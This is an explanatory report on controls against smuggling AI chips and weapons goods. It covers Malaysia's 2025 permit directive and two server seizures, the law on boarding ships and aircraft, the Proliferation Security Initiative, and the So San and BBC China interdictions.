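MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) defines the controlled chips by performance, using the limits in US rules. For example, it covers any chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and any computer containing one. The A100 is just above that limit and the H100 is far above it. The ministry's announcement referred to American-made chips, but the directive's list does not mention a chip's origin, so an officer needs to know only what is in the server.

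A company that wants to move such chips must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* includes the form, which has fields for the model, quantity, end user, final destination and air waybill number, if there is one. The ministry then decides whether the company needs a permit.

Applicants must also supply any re-export licence that the country of origin requires. A Malaysian official can therefore refuse a permit for servers bound for China because the US licence is missing, whereas Singapore doesn't enforce US controls as such. Once officers find the servers, they can check Malaysian records to establish that nobody notified the ministry, without waiting for an answer from Washington.

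The government based the directive on section 12 of the act, a catch-all provision for unlisted goods, rather than adding AI chips to its main list of strategic goods. Section 12 applies when a person knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods will support weapons of mass destruction. The definition of such support includes dealing with anyone engaged in that work. *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes this condition and links the directive to concern about traders using Malaysia to get around US controls.

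Someone smuggling servers to a Chinese internet company is evading US controls but may have no reason to think the buyer works on nuclear weapons, so a defence lawyer could argue that section 12 does not apply. Prosecutors could reply that the directive also requires anyone moving these chips to apply for a permit. Or they could charge the false declaration under other Malaysian laws, a possibility the directive mentions. The false declaration looks like the safer charge, because the boxes themselves provide most of the evidence.

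A person who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. The maximum fine for a company is RM20 million, about two-fifths of the value of either shipment, so losing the servers may cost a company more than the fine.

### Goods that never enter Malaysia

The servers were in a free commercial zone, a type of free trade zone meant for storing, repacking and forwarding goods. For most duties and taxes, Malaysian law treats goods there as if they were still outside the country. A crate can land, spend several days in a warehouse and fly out again without anyone paying import duty. (The June valuation includes duties and taxes that goods in transit would not normally owe, so the servers themselves were worth somewhat less than RM52.92 million.)

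The zone is still Malaysian territory, and customs officers inspect its warehouses. Under MITI's guideline, the chip rule applies there. Otherwise, smugglers could have avoided the rule by keeping the crates inside the airport.

Much of the smuggling that officers find in the zone involves goods meant to stay in Malaysia. In August 2025 they found 464,000 contraband cigarettes declared as "Courier Bags", which they believed were for the local market, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes illicit ciggies, drugs and e-bikes in multiple cases* (2025). A year earlier they had seized 196 kg of edible bird's nests that a syndicate had falsely declared as cargo for other countries, according to the national news agency, Bernama. The server smugglers apparently lied about the contents of their cargo but not about its leaving Malaysia. An officer who mainly looks for unpaid duty might give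 less attention to a crate that really is leaving.

Before opening a shipment, an officer usually sees an air waybill and a declaration. These documents list the sender, the recipient, the number of pieces, the weight, the route and a short description. There may also be an invoice with a price. Each of these details can help expose a false description, though none is conclusive.

Weight is a useful clue if the officer divides it by the number of pieces. The B300 servers described earlier weigh 137 to 208 kg per box when packed, so 72 of them would weigh about 10 to 15 tonnes. Memory modules and graphics cards rarely come in single items that heavy. But the officer can't calculate the weight per box if the waybill counts pallets instead, and ordinary server racks are heavy too.

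Value is less helpful. The October servers were worth roughly $2,000 to $3,000 a kilogram at those weights, which is high for power supplies or steel cases but normal for computer processors, and "components" could mean either. A smuggler can also write a lower price on the invoice, and an officer would have to know what the goods were to notice.

The recipient's name can suggest that the papers conceal the real buyer. In the bird's nest case, the smugglers listed a shipping agent as the recipient. This proves little by itself, because agents do receive cargo for their customers, but an officer can call the agent and ask who the buyer is. MITI's guideline tells companies to watch for shell companies and for goods going to free zones with no clear onward destination, and customs officers could watch for the same signs.

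The route may also make little commercial sense. Servers sent from Taiwan to Hong Kong through Kuala Lumpur, for example, would fly nearly 6,000 km instead of about 800, though customs has not named the countries in either case. Freight companies sometimes send cargo through distant hubs because space is cheap, so an officer would need more than a detour to suspect smuggling, such as a vague description and a newly formed recipient.

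A tip can replace this guesswork. In September 2025, Malaysian officers inspected a container at Port Klang on information from Saudi Arabia's narcotics agency, according to Bernama's *Drug Smuggling Attempts Worth RM6.65 Mln Foiled* (2025). American or Taiwanese officials, who have easier access to the manufacturers' sales records, could supply similar tips about servers.

No published account explains why officers inspected the server shipments. The June inspection may have been routine, or customs may have received a tip. By October, officers had been investigating for at least four months, and the smugglers had used the same airport again with almost the same false description. Searching the records for large consignments of "components" would have been an obvious next step.

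Officers may also find servers while looking for something else. Five days after the June seizure, customs at the airport found 4,760 vape cartridges containing methamphetamine inside computer casings, The Straits Times reports. An officer who opens computers to look for drugs has a good chance of noticing accelerators.

### After the seizures

The authorities confiscated the 72 servers in June and called in a Malaysian company that had helped arrange the shipment. The Star reports that they also detained one person and were investigating under section 12. Officials have not identified the person, described their alleged role, or said whether the detention continued.

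In October officials seized the 30 servers and again called in a Malaysian firm. They have not named the firm in either case, so it is unclear whether the same one handled both shipments. According to Popular AI, officials had made no arrests in the October case by the 28th. Reports from that day mention no charges or court-ordered forfeiture over either shipment.

Aspalila and her predecessor, Zulkifli Muhammad, declined to give more details while the investigations continued. They have not identified the seller, the buyer, the country of origin or the destination. News reports mention China because US policy prompted the rule, but Malaysian customs has not publicly said that either shipment was going there.

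Secrecy makes sense while officers are pursuing a network, but it may leave a dishonest distributor or customs broker undetected in the country the servers came from. It also keeps manufacturers from learning which buyer's next order to refuse. Malaysia could privately give the serial numbers to Nvidia, the server makers and BIS so they could trace the original sale without alerting the smugglers. No official has said whether it has done so.

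### Is the rule working?

The best evidence for the permit rule is that it changed what officers can do. Before July 2025 a smuggler could truthfully declare AI servers in transit, because Malaysia did not treat them as controlled goods. Now the smuggler must either give 30 days' notice, with the end user's name and any re-export licence, or make a false declaration, which gives officers grounds to seize the goods when they inspect them.

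The word "components" on two declarations is weak evidence that the Malaysian rule changed anyone's behaviour. The rule may have forced smugglers to lie about the contents, but the Keelung group also gave its servers a false name in Taiwan, where exporting them was not yet a crime. Smugglers may use false descriptions to get past officers at the start of the route or to avoid attention along the way.

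The seizures were also small. Together the two shipments were worth about $25 million, a twentieth of the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks in the Manhattan case. Those servers moved in 2025, and prosecutors have not said that they passed through Malaysia, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Still, it shows that two seizures of this size could barely reduce a large trade.

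If customs is right that one syndicate was responsible both times, the group lost 72 servers in June and still sent 30 higher-value servers through the same zone in October. It may have expected enough of its shipments to get through to cover such losses. It may also have been careless, or have already paid for the October servers and had nowhere else to send them.

American pressure gives Malaysia a reason to find smuggled servers and to publicise the ones it finds. The seizures did keep those servers from their buyers, but the incentive to publicise them makes the number of announcements a poor measure of how closely officers watch the airport. Better measures would be how many consignments officers open, how many of those contain undeclared servers, and how many notifications the ministry receives from honest shippers. A high rate of discovery in randomly chosen boxes would suggest that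 many more servers were passing unopened.

The rule appears to have made it easier to seize servers that officers find, but there is no good evidence yet that it has reduced the flow of smuggled servers. The US government does not seem reassured. Less than three weeks after the October announcement, BIS introduced new licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia.

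## The So San and the question of who may board a ship

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea. American officials had tracked the ship since it left North Korea. According to the officials' account in *The strange affair of the Yemeni Scud missiles* (Symonds, 2002), it flew no flag, its markings had been painted over, and it ignored an order to stop. The Navarra fired three bursts of warning shots. Under sacks of cement, the boarding party found 15 short-range missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid, which helps rocket fuel burn. Neither the missiles nor the acid appeared on the ship's cargo manifest, according to *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström, 2005), a legal study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

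Spain handed the ship to the United States, which began escorting it towards the American base at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Yemen then protested that it had bought the missiles and wanted them. On 11 December Washington released the ship with all its cargo. Ari Fleischer, the president's spokesman, said the United States had authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize the shipment" (White House, *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer*, 2002). No international law prohibited Yemen from buying missiles from North Korea.

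Politics also played a part in the release. Fleischer called Yemen a partner in the war on terrorism and said it had promised not to pass the missiles to anyone. Al-Bab's *The 'So San' affair* mentions experts who thought the United States would have found a technicality for confiscating the cargo if the buyer had been Iran. But the Nautilus Institute's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* calls the release legally correct, because North Korea had never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among governments to limit missile exports. Spanish officials had thought the false manifest was reason enough to hold the ship. North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded compensation.

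### Boarding a ship and keeping its cargo

On the high seas, a ship is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it. This rule is in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

A foreign navy can ask the flag state for permission to board. Without permission, a warship may board only on a few grounds, called the right of visit. Its officers must reasonably suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, the slave trade or unauthorised broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it is hiding that it has the same nationality as the warship. Smuggling missiles or servers is not one of these grounds, though states can add others by treaty.

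Cambodia had registered the So San, though accounts differ on whether the ship was flying Cambodia's flag. The painted-over markings gave the Spanish sailors good reason to suspect that it had no nationality, and that suspicion is enough to justify boarding a ship. But to keep the cargo, a state needs a law that makes the cargo illegal and applies to that ship, and neither Spain nor the United States had such a law in December 2002.

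Even when a ship is stateless, lawyers disagree about what a state may do after inspecting it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes one theory under which any state may exercise jurisdiction over the ship, and another that requires a connection to the state, such as the nationality of the crew or the owner. Whether a ship is stateless may also be disputed. In January 2026 American forces boarded the tanker Marinera, formerly the Bella 1, after Russia said it had let the ship sail under the Russian flag. RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent* points out that a genuine Russian registration would cast doubt on the legal basis for the boarding. The exception for stateless ships would rarely help states intercept AI chips, because a smuggler can put servers on an ordinary container ship with a genuine flag.

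Coastal states have wider powers, which shrink with distance from the shore:

| Where the ship is | What the coastal state may do about its cargo |
|---|---|
| In port or other internal waters | Board, search and seize under its own laws |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out | Much less if the ship is only passing through, though it may act against drug trafficking or a crime on board that affects the coast |
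| Contiguous zone, up to 24 nautical miles | Prevent or punish breaches of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws in its territory or territorial sea |
| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles | Almost nothing, since its rights there mainly concern natural resources |
| High seas | Nothing beyond what any other state may do |

The right to pass through another state's territorial sea is called innocent passage. Ahlström argues that a ship keeps this right even if it carries parts for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, provided nobody means to use them against the coastal state. Persbo and Davis (2004), in *Sailing Into Uncharted Waters*, think instead that a coastal state that has made the trafficking a crime may usually stop such a ship. If Ahlström is right, Singapore could do very little about a foreign ship that carried smuggled servers past its coast without calling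 there.

In port, a false manifest can be enough to justify seizing cargo. In 1999 Indian officials searched the Ku Wol San, a North Korean freighter that had called at an Indian port, and found missile parts apparently bound for Pakistan. They confiscated the parts because nobody had declared them, and later said they would have let properly declared goods go. Malaysian officers relied on a similar false declaration when they found servers declared as components at Kuala Lumpur airport. Ships are also easiest to search in port, where a crane can reach containers that are stacked under others and that sailors could not get to at sea.

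### From the So San to the PSI

The release embarrassed Washington. A day earlier, the White House had published a strategy that called interdiction a critical part of American efforts against weapons of mass destruction. On 31 May 2003, President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in a speech in Krakow. He said states needed the "means and authority" to seize such weapons in transit, and that the United States and its allies were working on new agreements to search planes and ships.

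Eleven countries, including Spain, held the first meeting in Madrid that June. At the next meeting, in Brisbane in July, they stressed that they would act within existing national and international law. Bush had proposed to create new authority, but the participants now mostly discussed how to use the authority they had. Ahlström suggests that they probably chose an informal arrangement because a treaty would have taken longer and might have needed their parliaments' approval.

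The PSI has no staff or budget of its own. Any state can join by endorsing its Statement of Interdiction Principles, and an informal group of 21 states plans exercises, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*.

### The Statement of Interdiction Principles

The participants issued the statement in Paris on 4 September 2003. It covers weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological), delivery systems such as missiles, and "related materials". Its fourth point, which has six parts, contains most of the practical commitments.

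| Point | What participants commit themselves to do | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop these goods from moving to and from states or groups "of proliferation concern" | None; the participants involved decide who is of concern |
| 2 | Share information quickly, protect one another's secrets and set aside resources | None |
| 3 | Review and strengthen their own laws, and work to strengthen international law | None; no particular result is necessary |
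| 4a | Not carry such cargo, or let anyone under their jurisdiction carry it | May require new national laws |
| 4b | Board and search suspect ships that fly their own flag, and seize the cargo | Flag states already had this power |
| 4c | "Seriously consider" letting other states board their ships | Each boarding still needs consent |
| 4d | Stop suspect ships in their own waters and contiguous zones, and set conditions for using their ports | Sound in port, but may conflict with innocent passage |
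| 4e | Make suspect aircraft in their airspace land for inspection, or refuse them overflight | States already had these powers |
| 4f | Inspect suspect cargo at ports and airfields used for transshipment, and seize what they find | States already had this power on their territory |

The PSI gives states no new legal powers. Participants undertake to act only within existing national and international law, and the statement does not authorise them to board a foreign ship on the high seas without consent. If the So San had sailed again in 2004 flying a Cambodian flag, the Navarra would have needed Cambodia's permission to board. Even with that permission, Spain would have had no law allowing it to keep the missiles.

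The initiative may still help states to use the powers they have, mainly through the exchange of information in point 2. *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, by Boese, describes five successful interdictions that the US government presented to foreign officials in 2008. In one, the United States warned a European government that a local company was about to ship coolers to Iran that could have been used in a reactor programme, and the government refused an export licence. In another, port officers acting on a tip inspected a shipment bound for Syria, seized American equipment for testing missile parts and returned it. None of the five descriptions mentions sailors boarding a ship at sea. The best-known success that the participants claim, the seizure of centrifuge parts from the BBC China, also took place in port.

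Boese questions how much credit the PSI deserves. Four of the five transactions broke UN resolutions or national export controls, so governments might have stopped them without it.

### Boarding agreements, Resolution 1540 and the 2005 protocol

The United States tried to get flag-state consent faster by signing agreements with countries that register many foreign-owned ships. It signed the first with Liberia in February 2004, and agreements with Panama and the Marshall Islands followed that year. By October 2007 it had eight. A few such agreements can cover a large share of the world's shipping, because owners often register ships in these countries even when they do business elsewhere.

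If an American crew meets a suspect ship that claims to be Liberian, the United States asks Liberia to confirm the registration and permit a search. Liberia may agree, search the ship itself, or refuse. If it acknowledges the request but does not answer within two hours, the United States may presume consent. Panama also has two hours, and the Marshall Islands has four.

If the Americans find evidence of weapons trafficking in the search, they may detain the ship. But the flag state keeps the first right to prosecute the crew and to seize or forfeit the cargo, unless it waives that right. Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* describes the agreements as authorising boarding without separate consent from the flag state. That overstates the agreements if, as Ahlström reports from the texts, the flag state can still refuse.

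Security Council Resolution 1540, which helped lead to Malaysia's export-control law, binds every UN member. The United States wanted it to authorise the interdiction of suspect ships, but dropped the clause to get the resolution passed after China and others objected. The final text calls on states to cooperate against trafficking in ways "consistent with international law", so it adds no power to board ships.

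The main change to treaty law came in October 2005, when states adopted a protocol to the 1988 convention on unlawful acts against ships. It has been in force since 2010 among the states that have joined it. The protocol makes it a crime to knowingly carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon by sea. It also covers equipment that would contribute significantly to making or delivering one, if the person transporting it intends that use. A server smuggler would normally lack that intention. The protocol's boarding procedure still requires the flag state's consent, but a state can declare in advance that others may board its ships if it has not replied to a request within four hours.

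### Members and absentees on the chip routes

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 names, including most of the countries that have figured in chip smuggling, such as Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Japan. South Korea, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates, Panama and Liberia are also on the list. It includes Cambodia, which was the So San's flag state, and Yemen, which was the customer for its cargo.

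China is not on the list of PSI endorsers, which also leaves out Hong Kong. Taiwan, India, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil are not on it either, nor is Russia, although it joined in 2004. Of the five countries in the American licence rule of November 2026, only Indonesia and Brazil have not endorsed the PSI. Most of the Keelung servers that reached China went from Taiwan through another place that is not on the list.

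Singapore joined the PSI within a year of the Krakow speech and has hosted two of the exercises held since 2014. It can participate while refusing to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls because each PSI participant is expected to act under its own law. Malaysia was warier at first. In 2004, it and Indonesia rejected an American proposal to use special forces to police the Strait of Malacca. Malaysia has since endorsed the PSI, which leaves decisions about Malaysian waters to Malaysia.

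China has questioned the initiative's legality from the beginning and objects to American seizures at sea more generally. After the US Coast Guard seized an oil tanker in December 2025, a Chinese spokesman called the arbitrary seizure of foreign vessels a serious violation of international law, according to Xinhua's *U.S. arbitrary seizure of foreign vessels serious violation of int'l law* (2025). He also rejected unilateral sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. American chip controls are unilateral too, so Beijing would probably respond at least as strongly if the US Navy boarded a ship over a container of B300s.

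### Objections to the PSI, and replies

Critics object that the participants choose their own targets. The statement defines a state "of proliferation concern" by its efforts to obtain or transfer weapons, regardless of whether any treaty forbids it to have them. Boese reports that Washington uses the PSI against Iran, North Korea and Syria but not against India or Pakistan, which built secret networks to buy nuclear equipment. Participants can reply that they still need a lawful basis for every stop, so the label doesn't expand their powers, but this doesn't answer the complaint that they use those powers selectively.

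"Related materials" pose a further difficulty because many have ordinary civilian uses, and the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons protect trade in them for peaceful purposes. States could base their laws on the lists that exporting countries already use, as Ahlström suggests, but governments wrote those lists to decide which exports need a licence, not to ban shipments altogether.

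The clearest conflict with the law of the sea is in point 4d, because it treats ports and territorial seas alike. In 1989 the United States agreed with the Soviet Union that ships have a right of innocent passage through territorial seas whatever their cargo. The statement asks only for "appropriate" actions, which a careful government can read as lawful ones. Under that reading, point 4d is legal but adds very little that a government could use against a ship that is just passing through.

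Some supporters of interdiction would justify boarding a ship without consent as self-defence. France did this in the 1950s and 1960s, when it searched foreign ships suspected of carrying arms to Algeria, and the flag states strongly criticised it. A state could also plead necessity, which can excuse an illegal act if it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. Persbo and Davis think a nuclear device on its way to terrorists might qualify, but that a government would struggle to show an imminent threat from a single shipment of materials. The argument would be weaker still for AI chips, which a buyer has to install and run for months before they produce anything dangerous.

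Others blame the law itself for leaving traffickers free to use the high seas. Ahlström replies that the rules developed over centuries to protect trade and prevent conflicts between states. Governments have made exceptions for slavery, piracy and drugs, and could agree on one for weapons of mass destruction. He thinks they should do so by changing the law of the sea directly, with more countries taking part. This would be slow, and China could reject the change, but a boarding would then be much less likely to start a dispute over piracy.

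### Aircraft

Because chips mostly travel by air, the rules for aircraft matter more to smugglers than the rules for ships. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial sea, and aircraft have no right of innocent passage there. Scheduled airlines need the state's permission to operate there. Other civil flights may cross without asking first, but must land if the state tells them to. Military and other government aircraft need prior approval.

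Once an aircraft is on the runway, local officers may search it and apply their customs laws to the cargo, even if the cargo never leaves a free trade zone. Ahlström expects most seizures of air cargo to happen at customs before take-off.

A state can also stop a flight by refusing to let it through its airspace. In June 2007 a government denied overflight to a Syrian plane due to fly to North Korea and back, after the United States shared its suspicion that the plane would collect missile-related cargo. The flight never took place. Denying overflight works best when the aircraft has few other routes. It would be a clumsy way to stop one crate of servers on a commercial cargo flight, because it would also block other people's goods.

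States have very little power over foreign aircraft in flight. There is no right of visit over the high seas, and nobody can board a cargo plane in mid-air. Even in its own airspace, a state must not use weapons against a civil aircraft in flight or endanger the people on board when intercepting one. States added this rule to the convention in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. If a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong takes off with smuggled servers, Malaysia can ask the crew to turn back while the plane is still in its airspace. After that, Hong Kong's officers are probably the next who can open the crate.

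### A boarding off Sri Lanka in 2025

In November 2025 American special forces boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka and took cargo travelling from China to Iran. Faucon and Seligman (2025) broke the story in The Wall Street Journal, under the title *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*. US officials told them that the goods had uses in conventional weapons and were going to companies that buy for Iran's missile programme. The Americans destroyed the goods and let the ship continue, according to a Reuters summary by Ward, *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*. Kurdistan24's *U.S. Forces Board Vessel in Indian Ocean, Seize Cargo Bound for Iran* reports that an official also described the boarding to The New York Times. The evidence that the raid happened is therefore fairly good, though it comes from anonymous officials on one side.

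The legal basis is less clear. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) points to Security Council Resolution 1929, a 2010 measure against Iran that came back into force in September 2025, though China and Russia dispute this. The resolution requires states to seize and dispose of banned missile goods found in an inspection. Spain and the United States had no such legal basis for seizing the So San's cargo. But an inspection on the high seas still requires the flag state's consent. According to the magazine, the ship was probably the Panama-flagged Honestar. If so, the United States could have asked Panama for permission under their 2004 agreement, but nobody has said whether it did.

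The boarding is evidence that the United States will stop Chinese goods at sea when it considers them important enough. It is a weak precedent for chips, however, because no Security Council resolution bans sending AI servers to China, and China could veto any that was proposed.

Different rules apply in wartime. On 19 April 2026, during the US conflict with Iran, an American destroyer disabled the Iranian container ship Touska, and marines then boarded it. *Seized Iranian ship likely carrying equipment deemed dual-use, US sources say* (Saul, 2026) cites maritime security sources as saying the ship was probably carrying goods with both civilian and military uses. Iran's military said the ship had come from China, and Beijing expressed concern about its "forced interception", according to Reuters' *China voices concern over US seizure of Iranian cargo ship* (2026). Just Security considers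 the capture lawful because a state at war may blockade its enemy's ports and capture enemy merchant ships.

States at war may also seize contraband, meaning goods of military use bound for the enemy. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *Blockade Update* (2026) includes a US Navy notice of 16 April that lists integrated circuits and computing systems as contraband if they are bound for Iran and the circumstances point to military use. An AI server on its way to Iran's armed forces would count as contraband. But the United States cannot use this power against shipments to China while the two countries are at peace.

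### Whether AI chips count as "related materials"

The PSI's statement does not define "related materials", but Resolution 1540 defines the term for its own purposes. Its definition covers goods that are on a national control list or fall under a relevant treaty or arrangement, and that could be used to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Advanced accelerators are on the American control list, and engineers can use them to simulate explosions or missile flight, so a government could reasonably argue that they qualify.

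The destination is a bigger obstacle. The PSI covers shipments to and from states or groups "of proliferation concern", a label Washington has applied to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The PSI would cover H100s bound for a North Korean missile laboratory but, on any ordinary reading, not B300s bound for an internet company in Shenzhen. The United States could try to call China a state of proliferation concern, since the participants in an operation decide which states and groups qualify. But Malaysia and Singapore would have little reason to agree, and the label would not give anyone a right to board a ship.

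Participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) have not widened its scope to include computing power as such. Experts from 26 countries issued the *APER Joint Statement* (2025) after an exercise in Tokyo that December. The statement still refers to weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials. It mentions cryptocurrency and intangible transfers of technology as newer problems, but not AI chips. A customs officer in Kuala Lumpur who gets a tip about smuggled servers may well know the caller from a PSI exercise, but would need authority under Malaysian law to open the crate.

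## The BBC China and the centrifuge parts bound for Libya

Ten months after Washington released the So San, it arranged to stop another ship with a weapons cargo, and this time the buyer did not get the goods. The BBC China was carrying parts for uranium centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed to raise the share of uranium-235, an isotope that can fuel a power station or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb. In early October 2003 the ship's German owner let it sail to Taranto, Italy, so nobody had to board it by force, and officials there removed five containers.

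### An order for 10,000 centrifuges

The sellers were a group of middlemen around Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist who had built up Pakistan's centrifuge programme. Libyan officials met Khan in Istanbul in 1997 to ask for centrifuges, according to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). Libya later ordered 10,000 of an advanced type called the L-2. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) estimates that a plant of that size needed about a million parts. The first parts arrived in December 2002, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.

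Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, placed part of the order with Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff. He told the company the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, supervised the work at the factory. He took back each drawing when the staff had finished the part and erased the copies on the factory's computers, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The raw material was 300 tonnes of aluminium, which needed no licence.

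The police concluded that the company's managers did not know what they were making. The police had a motive to say so, since much of their statement defends Malaysia against the charge of breaking rules. But John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, also appeared to accept the company's explanation, according to Dawn's *N-trading*.

The factory sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The BBC China was carrying goods from the fourth, according to RUSI. The earlier three probably reached Libya, because the IAEA found that many parts had arrived there by the end of 2003.

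An alert customs officer would have had trouble stopping any of the shipments. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's own nuclear experts, who could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. They could have fitted many industrial machines, so an officer could not tell what they were for without knowing who had ordered them.

### How the ship came to Taranto

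The CIA and Britain's MI6 did know, because they had spent years getting agents inside Khan's network. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, describes the CIA's choice. If it acted on the first shipment it learned of, the network would discover the leak and could rebuild itself. If it waited, it would learn more, but some parts would get through.

In late September 2003 the agencies discovered that the BBC China was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003). A seizure would alert Khan, so President Bush and CIA director George Tenet first approached Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in New York. On 25 September Tenet showed Musharraf drawings that Khan had stolen from Pakistan and sold.

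The ship belonged to a Hamburg company, BBC Chartering and Logistic. American officials told the German government about the cargo, and the company was then asked to help. The freighter changed course soon after leaving the Suez Canal, when it was less than two days from Libya. A US Navy ship escorted it to Italy, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). It reached Taranto on 3 or 4 October, and American and Italian officials there gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. US military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse.

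| Party | What it agreed to | Why this mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The shipowner | Sending the ship to Taranto | An owner can change its own ship's route, so no navy needed a legal right to stop it |
| Germany | The operation against a German company's ship | The owner was under German jurisdiction |
| Italy | Letting the ship in and inspecting its cargo | A ship in port is subject to local law |
| The flag state | Nothing that officials have made public | Its consent would have been needed for a foreign navy to board on the high seas |

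Tobey and RUSI both call the ship German-flagged, but its port of registry appears to have been in Antigua and Barbuda. If so, German consent alone would not have allowed the US Navy to board it at sea. This didn't matter because the owner cooperated. If the owner had refused, the Americans would have had less than two days to get permission from the flag state before the ship reached Libya.

The Italian law under which officials took the containers is unclear. American officials told reporters at the time that the cargo was not on the ship's manifest, but Tobey says the manifest listed it as "used machine parts". Perhaps the American officials meant only that the manifest did not mention centrifuges. A false description would have given Italian customs officers a reason to hold the goods, much as it did for the officers who found servers at Kuala Lumpur airport.

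The wooden boxes inside still had the Malaysian company's logo. On 10 November, CIA and MI6 officers went to the Malaysian police and gave them the names of Tahir and the factory.

### What the officials took and what they missed

The police list 25,442 parts of nine kinds from the containers. They include 2,208 casings, so if each centrifuge needs one, the cargo held casings for about a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered. It held no rotors, the fast-spinning central parts of a centrifuge, and Libya had not received any for its L-2 order from other suppliers either. IAEA inspectors found the L-2 parts in Libya still in their boxes, so the seizure delayed a plant that was far from ready to run.

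Estimates of the cargo's value differ widely. American officials valued it at tens of millions of dollars, but the Malaysian factory charged only about RM13 million, then about $3.4 million, for all four shipments. The officials may have been using the price Libya paid Khan's network, which was far more than the parts cost to make. The CIA believed the whole deal was worth $100 million. When it told the Libyans this, they said they had thought the price was $200 million.

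The IAEA reported in May 2004 that a container of L-2 centrifuge parts had arrived in Libya that March, having "escaped the attention" of the authorities who seized the BBC China. Libya, which had renounced its weapons programme by then, told the inspectors about the container and gave it up.

How the container reached Libya is uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA* (2004) places it aboard the BBC China in October, and the Mail & Guardian (2004) reports that the ship carried it on to Libya after the inspection. But the ship had been less than two days from Libya, and the container took five months to get there. A Reuters report in Business Recorder (2004) quotes an expert familiar with the investigation as saying that the parts were assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai, so they may have come on a later ship.

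Tahir told the Malaysian police that officials at Taranto had also left on board aluminium castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier, bound for a workshop in Libya. He said he sent electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and nobody stopped that either. Tahir was under investigation when he made these claims, but they fit the method used at Taranto. If officials asked the captain only for containers whose numbers they already had, they would have missed anything their informants did not know about.

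The seizure uncovered only part of Libya's order. South African police later raided a company called Tradefin and found pumps, valves and piping for 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Libya also said some parts it had ordered never arrived. A US official told the Arms Control Association that the suppliers might have cheated Libya, taken the parts back or let someone else have them.

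### Whether it was a PSI operation

When the seizure became public on 31 December 2003, the State Department's spokesman, Adam Ereli, called it a major success for the PSI, according to VOA's *US Says Libyan-Bound Nuclear Equipment Seized* (2003). Bolton and Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, repeated the claim over the next year and a half. (Rice once said that the cargo had come from North Korea, which was wrong.)

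John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the operation, told *Arms Control Today* in May 2005 that it was "separate" from the PSI and had come out of earlier work to track Khan's network. A foreign official who knew the operation also said that it was in the spirit of the PSI but was not a PSI operation. Boese (2005), in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, reports both statements and notes that Germany had stopped weapons goods in transit before the initiative existed.

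By then the government was already more careful about crediting the PSI. Rice, now secretary of state, said only that it had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman explained that other efforts had also helped to find and stop the shipment.

Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, replied to Wolf that the distinction did not matter. He argued that the PSI exists to make such operations easier, so any interdiction by its participants counts as a success. Boese reported in 2008 that a US official later went further and defined a PSI success as stopping anything on its way to "a proliferation destination". Under that definition, the PSI would get credit for seizures that customs services would have made without it.

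Rademaker's reply is reasonable if the aim is to have fewer such shipments, but it does not support Rice's original claim, made in 2004, that the PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. That claim is true only if the initiative helped stop it.

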